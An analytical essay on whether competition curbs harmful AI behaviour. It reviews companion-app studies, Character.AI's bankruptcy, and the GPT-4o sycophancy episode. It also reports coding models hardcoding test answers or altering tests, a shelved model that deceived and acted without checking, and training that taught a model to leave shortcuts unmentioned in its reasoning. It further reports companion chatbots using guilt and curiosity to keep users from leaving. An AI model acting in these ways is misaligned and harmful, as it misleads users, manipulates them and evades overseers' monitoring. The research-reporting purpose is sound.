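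The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of the original use was habit. People with the limit-setting tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, without being paid. Someone who fully controlled their use would have no reason to restrict it in advance. Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that weak self-control causes 31% of social media use, or about 47 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps.

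People would still choose the other 69% of their use if they had perfect self-control. The estimate also depends on the model, which extrapolates from people's responses to a few weeks of payments and limits to their use in general. Even so, an app that sells advertising earns money from the unwanted 47 minutes just as it does from the rest.

People are probably less likely to use an assistant more than they meant to if they open it for a particular job, such as translating a contract. A chatbot for passing the time is much more like social media. Some products serve both purposes, and a user may open an assistant to plan dinner and still be talking to it an hour later.

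### Staying because everyone else does

Some users would like a product to disappear but would lose out if they alone stopped using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth, 2025) studied American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students at their university to deactivate together. The researchers put some of these choices into effect, so answers could cost participants real money.

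| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The usual way to value a free product is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. In a study of students, TikTok was worth $59 a month to its users by that measure. But that figure is what a student would lose by leaving TikTok while everyone else stayed, not what students gain from TikTok existing. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed, and the rest were not. These results may not hold for other users, since students' friends are mostly on the same campus. Four weeks without a platform is also too short to show what students would do instead.

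Switching to a better rival would not help these users, since they would be alone there too. This kind of trap may be even harder to escape than an addiction, because each student needs the others to leave at the same time.

This mechanism mostly doesn't apply to AI companions, because people without one don't miss social events as a result. It can apply to assistants for work and study. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and an assistant can make each cover letter more impressive. An applicant without it is at a disadvantage, but if all 100 use it, their chances are the same as before and the employer learns less about them. Each applicant could sensibly pay for the assistant while preferring that nobody had it. This doesn't apply when the assistant adds something real, such as a working program, because one user's gain isn't simply another's loss.

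### Loneliness and time spent with a chatbot

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They are the AI products most like social media, since people use them for the conversation itself. They might be demoralising if they left users less able or willing to seek other company.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

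Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more inclined to use it compulsively. They also spent less time with other people. The results account for participants' starting scores, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

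Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or holidays could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

The comparison between voices is more awkward for anyone who equates engagement with harm. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those with text, but at equal amounts of use they were less dependent on it. This advantage faded among heavier users. (The comparison is also less clean than the random assignment suggests, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.)

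The trial is weak evidence about companion apps. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot. If companion apps mainly harm people who talk to them for hours, as gambling machines mainly harm their heaviest users, the trial included few or none of those people.

### Companions that make it hard to say goodbye

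Some companion apps put pressure on users who try to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read every reply and marked those that used guilt, neediness, curiosity or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving.

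| App | Share of goodbyes that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a stated public purpose, would lower it to 31%. The differences between apps support the case for competition, because a user who dislikes being pestered can find an app that doesn't do it. The audit did not show how much of this behaviour the companies intended. The developers may have asked for clingy characters, or the models may have learned to talk that way from stories and chat logs.

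De Freitas and colleagues then tested how these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit, and participants could leave or carry on. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

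| Reply to a goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
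| Begs, because it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five lines kept people in the chat longer, and enjoyment didn't explain it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line made participants more curious but didn't change how much they enjoyed the chat. Many of those who carried on were being polite, and three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving. Staying with an assistant has so far served as a sign that people value it, but these people stayed longer without valuing the conversation more.

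Customers would punish some of these tactics. The begging and the grabbed arm raised the wish to quit by 24 and 28 points respectively, so an app that used them might lose more from users leaving than it gained from longer conversations. But the line that kept people longest did not raise the wish to quit. A company that tested all five tactics on its users and kept whatever improved its figures would drop the crude ones and keep the subtle one, so competition would not remove the most effective manipulation.

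The experiments are artificial in ways that could matter. Participants had spent at most 15 minutes with Jessie, and those who rated how much they wanted to quit the app had never used it. An extra 82 seconds is also not long on its own. Someone who encounters the same trick every night may stop falling for it or come to resent it, and either would make competition more likely to drive such apps out.

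### Character.AI from its peak to its sale

One of the six apps has since gone through bankruptcy. Character.AI lets people talk to characters, many created by other users. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) estimates that it had 35 million downloads in its first year and a half, and more than 4 million a month in the summer of 2024. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots designed to gain his trust and keep him engaged had replaced the people in his life. Other families also sued. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month (Fortune, 2025).

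In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including two suicides, Law360 reports. The next day, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state's attorney general alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

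Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and kept the service running while it looked for a buyer. It warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. A company called Smirks and Pangs first agreed to pay $10 million, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). An auction then raised the price to more than $32 million in cash and other value. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million.

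The buyer intends to keep operating the platform, and adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale excludes accounts of users under 18. A court hearing on the deal was due on 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, the product will stay on the market even though the company failed, and the new owner will decide whether the chatbots keep responding to a quarter of goodbyes with manipulation.

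### What ended the company

Users did leave in large numbers. The blog Robo Rhythms puts the peak at around 28 million monthly users in mid-2024, a figure to treat with some caution. The number had fallen to 20 million by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and to about 12 million by the time of the bankruptcy. But the company's finances improved over the same period.

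| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 28 million (mid-year) | 20 million (February) | 12 million |
| Computing costs per month | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7 million (January to August) |
| Revenue per month | $0.6 million (January) | $2.5 million (mid-year) | $5.3 million (August) |

In 2026, the average Character.AI user cost the company about 58 cents a month in computing and brought in about 44 cents, even in the company's best month, so losing an average user saved it money. Character.AI had been most popular when it earned almost nothing from its users. The computing costs come from the chief executive's sworn statement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Most of the revenue figures come from the same statement, as reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

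Character.AI's costs were high enough to bankrupt it even without lawsuits. In 2026, it spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff alone, about $4 million more than it took in. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

However, an AI company can survive losses as long as investors keep funding it, and according to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators had frightened investors away from Character.AI. Harm to users therefore probably helped to end the company through courts and investors. Customers leaving because they judged the product harmful seem to have played little part.

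Users' reasons for leaving don't suggest such a judgment either. Some were under 18, and the company had shut them out of its main feature. Robo Rhythms blames product changes that annoyed the most committed users. Those who remained spent about two hours a day on the product, although it is unclear from the chief executive's statement whether this average predates the restrictions on teenagers.

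Companion apps have kept growing. They earned $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Some of the products that disappeared had satisfied customers. DoNews (2026) describes a Chinese companion called Lin Li, whose online service closed after 29 days, although 82% of its reviews had been positive at one point. The article describes running costs as a constraint on all such products. At present, competition among companions appears to select for low computing costs and revenue per user more than for the products' effects on users.

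Cheaper computing would weaken even that pressure. Character.AI had begun to earn money like a gambling machine, from time and extra purchases. It introduced adverts in mid-2025, and by August 2026 they brought in $2.5 million a month, nearly half its revenue. If each conversation costs less to run than its adverts earn, the company will profit most from the users who talk for five hours a day, who used to be its most expensive.

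### Whether users value something researchers miss

Perhaps these users are not worse off. Two hours a day with a fictional character may look like a waste to a researcher but be the best part of the user's day. Smokers enjoy smoking, and most gamblers know they will lose money in the end. A study that measures only loneliness or years of life will miss pleasure, comfort and relief from boredom, which the users themselves are best placed to weigh.

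Companions can do some good by researchers' measures. Contrary Research reports that a set of six studies from 2024 found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching videos. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, also cite evidence that companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users reacted with something like grief, and some users of GPT-4o protested in similar terms when OpenAI withdrew it. These reactions probably reflect more than habit, though they don't prove that the products were good for the people using them.

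This reply works best against outsiders who disapprove of other people's pleasures, and much less well when users themselves disapprove. Two-thirds of American smokers said they wanted to quit. Some may have said so only because they felt they should, but more than half had tried to quit within the previous year. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) found that in the United States and Canada, the people most likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes went up. If smoking were simply a pleasure that researchers had failed to count, a higher price should have made these people less happy.

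The social media studies are harder to dismiss, because participants acted on their views. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study limited their own use when they got a tool for it. Many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study preferred a month without TikTok, so long as their classmates were off it too. Their answers presumably took into account everything they enjoyed about TikTok, as well as anything else the researchers had failed to count.

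The same kind of evidence is mostly missing for AI. The studies of companions measured loneliness, dependence and the wish to quit an imaginary app, but not whether regular users would prefer their companion never to have existed. Most could well say no, since a companion creates little fear of being left out, and that fear largely explained the TikTok result.

The technical workers in METR's survey would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests that the tools help them, but the figure has the same flaw as the $59. A programmer may value AI that highly because it helps, or because their colleagues would still have it. To find out which, METR would have to ask what programmers would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone in their field to go a month without it.

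## What has removed unhelpful behaviour from AI systems so far

Since early 2025, AI companies have removed or reduced several unhelpful behaviours in their models, and they have often explained why. Four kinds of pressure can prompt such changes. Suppose an assistant praises café owners' bad business plans. The owners can cancel their subscriptions, or they can keep paying and complain. The developer's own testers can notice the praise before any café owner sees it. A court or regulator can make the developer pay for the damage or change the product.

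The case for competition relies mainly on customers leaving. Complaints can work faster because they usually describe the fault, while a cancelled subscription shows only that someone was unhappy. The effects of the two are hard to separate, since a developer may listen to complaints because it expects cancellations to follow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

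OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, or scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

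The model generally did well in automated tests before release. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

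All users had the update by Friday. By Sunday, after two days of watching user feedback and other signals, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Complaints, helped by OpenAI's own monitoring, led the company to remove the sycophantic behaviour. Customers leaving played no visible part, and few monthly subscriptions would have run out in so short a time. OpenAI's published specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but that had not been enough to prevent it.

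Users liked the model in a trial but objected to it within days of its release, possibly because the trial measured averages. Suppose an update makes 95 of every 100 conversations slightly more pleasant, gaining 1 point each, and makes the other five much worse, losing 10 points each. The average rises by 0.45 points, so the update does better in the trial. After the release, people post the five bad conversations online but not the other 95. Public complaints can therefore reveal faults that an average hides, if somebody recognises the bad conversations as bad.

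The complaints led OpenAI to go back to a version that it called more balanced, which reduced the flattery but did not eliminate it. Conlon and Schwardmann later found some flattery in every model they tested.

### The demand to have GPT-4o back

Less than four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some people had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style.

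These customers wanted the milder version that had replaced the April update after OpenAI withdrew it. The two protests are therefore consistent with experiments in which people liked some flattery but not too much. They also show that complaints push a product towards what customers like, which happened to be less flattery in April and more warmth in August.

OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

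The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. Other subscribers may have switched to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI had made it more like GPT-4o. The retirement is therefore poor evidence that customers had turned against GPT-4o's style. Companies that had built GPT-4o into their own software could still use it.

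Letting users adjust an assistant's manner helps people who want a blunt assistant. It does less for the café owner who doesn't suspect that the praise is unearned, because that owner has no reason to turn the warmth down and may well turn it up.

### Coding models that cheat on their tests

Competition has a better chance of removing unhelpful behaviour from coding assistants, because customers who want working programs dislike code that only appears to work. Programmers check a program with automatic tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the result with the expected one. A model can pass without solving the problem, either by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results or by altering the tests.

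Anthropic described this cheating in February 2025 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and risks that the company published at release. The cheating came from training on task rewards and usually followed several failed attempts to do the task honestly.

People who tried the model before release did not notice the cheating, because it was rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found it by running automated classifiers, which search for suspicious patterns, on records of the model's training. The company reduced the cheating before launch but did not eliminate it, and customers soon encountered it. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, repeatedly asked for a function and kept getting code that stored the answers for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and did not work for other inputs.

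The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an example of the cheating. Anthropic asked its models to write a function that calculates integrals and supplied four tests, one of which wrongly expected 0.15 instead of about 0.84. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, failed the faulty test, and then added lines that returned the expected number for each of the four tests. It announced that all tests passed and mentioned the special cases only in a list of the function's features, so a programmer in a hurry could easily have accepted the code.

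Anthropic also gave the models coding tasks that were impossible because of a hidden flaw, so the right response was to report the problem. In one version, the request asked them not to write code just for the tests and to say if the task was unreasonable. The table gives Anthropic's figures as corrected in September 2025.

| Share of attempts in which the model cheated | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
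|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that tempted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged by classifiers | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, request with a plea not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| Tasks in one training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |

The newer models, released only three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated much less. The first two rows make the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because Anthropic picked those tasks because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble with them. The training environment is a fairer comparison, and the rate there also fell by about three-quarters. But both new models still cheated on half of the impossible tasks when given an ordinary request.

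Asking the model to avoid the behaviour made no difference with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but worked well with its successors. Customers who know about the problem can therefore avoid most of it by adding a few sentences to their requests, much as informed hotel guests protect themselves in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Customers who don't know get the default behaviour. The best-informed customers then have less reason to leave, and the developer hears less from the people most able to describe the fault.

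Anthropic's own testing found Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating first, and customers' complaints probably made fixing it more urgent. There is little sign that customers left, and those on OpenRouter adopted the model quickly. They presumably thought its strengths outweighed the occasional fake solution.

The problem persisted in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card of April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when the request warned against it, and that these rates were lower than any earlier model's. But Claude Sonnet 4 had cheated on 7% with a warning a year before, so Anthropic must have changed the problems or how it judged them, and the two sets of figures can't be used to measure its progress. The notes also list cases of models deleting failing tests and entering made-up data into what looked like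 live systems. In October 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading.

Twenty months of competition have made cheating less common in at least one developer's models but have not eliminated it, even though many customers can detect it and easily switch. One reason is that cheating comes from the same training that makes the models good at coding. More training on task rewards tends to produce more cheating, so cheating can return with each new model and the developer has to suppress it again.

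### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed the company's internal safety standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking first, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI rejected the model after its own testing, before any customer had used it.

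Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help. Customers pay for that ability. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI may have lost only a few weeks. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have held back a model it needed to catch up with a rival.

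This case is important despite its short duration because customers can't easily discover deception. An agent that falsely reports having checked 200 invoices gives its user the same message as one that has checked them. In April 2025, users could see the flattery, and someone only had to recognise it, but a user of GPT-6.1 Astra might have had to repeat the work to notice anything wrong.

OpenAI's tests became stricter after the GPT-4o episode. In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had used its deception tests more to track general progress than to block a release. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch from then on, even when user trials looked good. By September 2026, it also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

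OpenAI has also acted for reasons other than pressure from customers. It stopped some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used the pause to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

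### How a penalty can hide a fault instead of removing it

Testing and complaints put pressure on whatever the tester or customer can see. If that is only a sign of the fault, the sign may disappear while the fault remains. Google published an example in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

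Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, which did not contribute to any product, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well as to the answers (main results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, words to do with cheating became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

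Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total then rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

An engineer who looked only at the wording would conclude that the penalty had worked, but the number of shortcuts had risen and the number left unmentioned had quadrupled.

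This can happen because of how solutions are scored. Suppose a solution earns 10 points if it passes the tests and loses 6 if the grader notices a shortcut. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass 30% of the time, they earn 3 points on average. A shortcut that the model discusses openly earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the grader can recognise shortcuts only from the model's reasoning, a shortcut that the model doesn't mention earns the full 10. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut even if the model has no intention to deceive.

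In a similar run at Google, the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning shortcuts in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in cheating, since training that rewards passing the tests can increase cheating by itself.

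Anthropic's figures for its coding models may contain a milder example. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the cheating that classifiers recognised fell by about nine-tenths, from 44% to 4%. Cheating as measured by hidden tests, which the model never sees and so can't write special code for, fell by only about half, from 23% to 12%. The newer model's shortcuts may have been harder to recognise. However, hidden tests can also fail code with honest mistakes, and the classifiers had counted some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts that didn't make its code fail the hidden tests.

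Customers could have the same effect on flattery. Suppose users complain about an assistant that calls every idea brilliant, and the developer trains the model to stop using such words. The assistant might still approve the café plan, but in measured language and with two minor reservations. The café owner would then be more likely to believe it, just as people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described an approving chatbot as objective. Nobody has shown that this happened after April 2025. Researchers could check by giving the older and newer models the same bad plans and comparing their verdicts instead of their tone.

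### Whether fear of losing customers drives the testing

A defender of competition can accept all of this and still credit the market, arguing that developers test their models because they expect to lose customers if they don't, so testing is part of how a well-run company competes. Few businesses would keep an agent that lied to them and opened applications without permission. The GPT-4o case shows how this could work. Customers complained, OpenAI promised stricter tests, and 16 months later it held back a model because of its deception.

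Developers have other reasons to test, though. Some of their staff believe that badly behaved AI is dangerous. The lawsuits against Character.AI showed that harming users can be very expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had to consider investors because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that uses its own models would have a reason to test them even if it had no competitors. For example, an agent that deceives OpenAI's engineers can spoil the company's research.

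The explanations lead to different predictions, which outsiders could check with enough information from the companies.

| Situation | If fear of losing customers drives testing | If other motives drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers would never notice the fault | Developers test for it lightly | Developers test for it as strictly as for visible faults |
| Customers like the fault | Developers release the model | Developers block it despite good trials with users |
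| Only the developer's staff will use the model | Standards are lower | Standards are much the same |
| Customers can't easily leave | Standards slip | Standards hold |

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it until customers complained. That fits the customer explanation, but it also means that fear of losing customers had not been enough to make OpenAI create the test beforehand. The evaluation that models must pass before OpenAI's staff can use them fits the other motives better, as does the two-week pause in training, which followed an incident and not a loss of business. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers and made different decisions in August 2026, but they were also dealing with different models, so the contrast is less useful than it looks.

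The most informative case would be a model that customers preferred in trials but its developer blocked anyway. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 and released the model. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example of the opposite decision, if people who tried it preferred it to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the results of any such trials, along with the number of subscriptions cancelled on each day of the GPT-4o episode. A sharp rise in cancellations before the Sunday night would suggest that losing customers, or the fear of losing more, influenced the decision to withdraw the update.

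Even if defenders of competition are right about developers' motives, fear of losing customers leads developers to test only for faults that customers would leave over if they knew about them. Deception is probably one of these faults, but flattery may not be, and in August 2025 the same fear gave OpenAI a reason to bring back GPT-4o.
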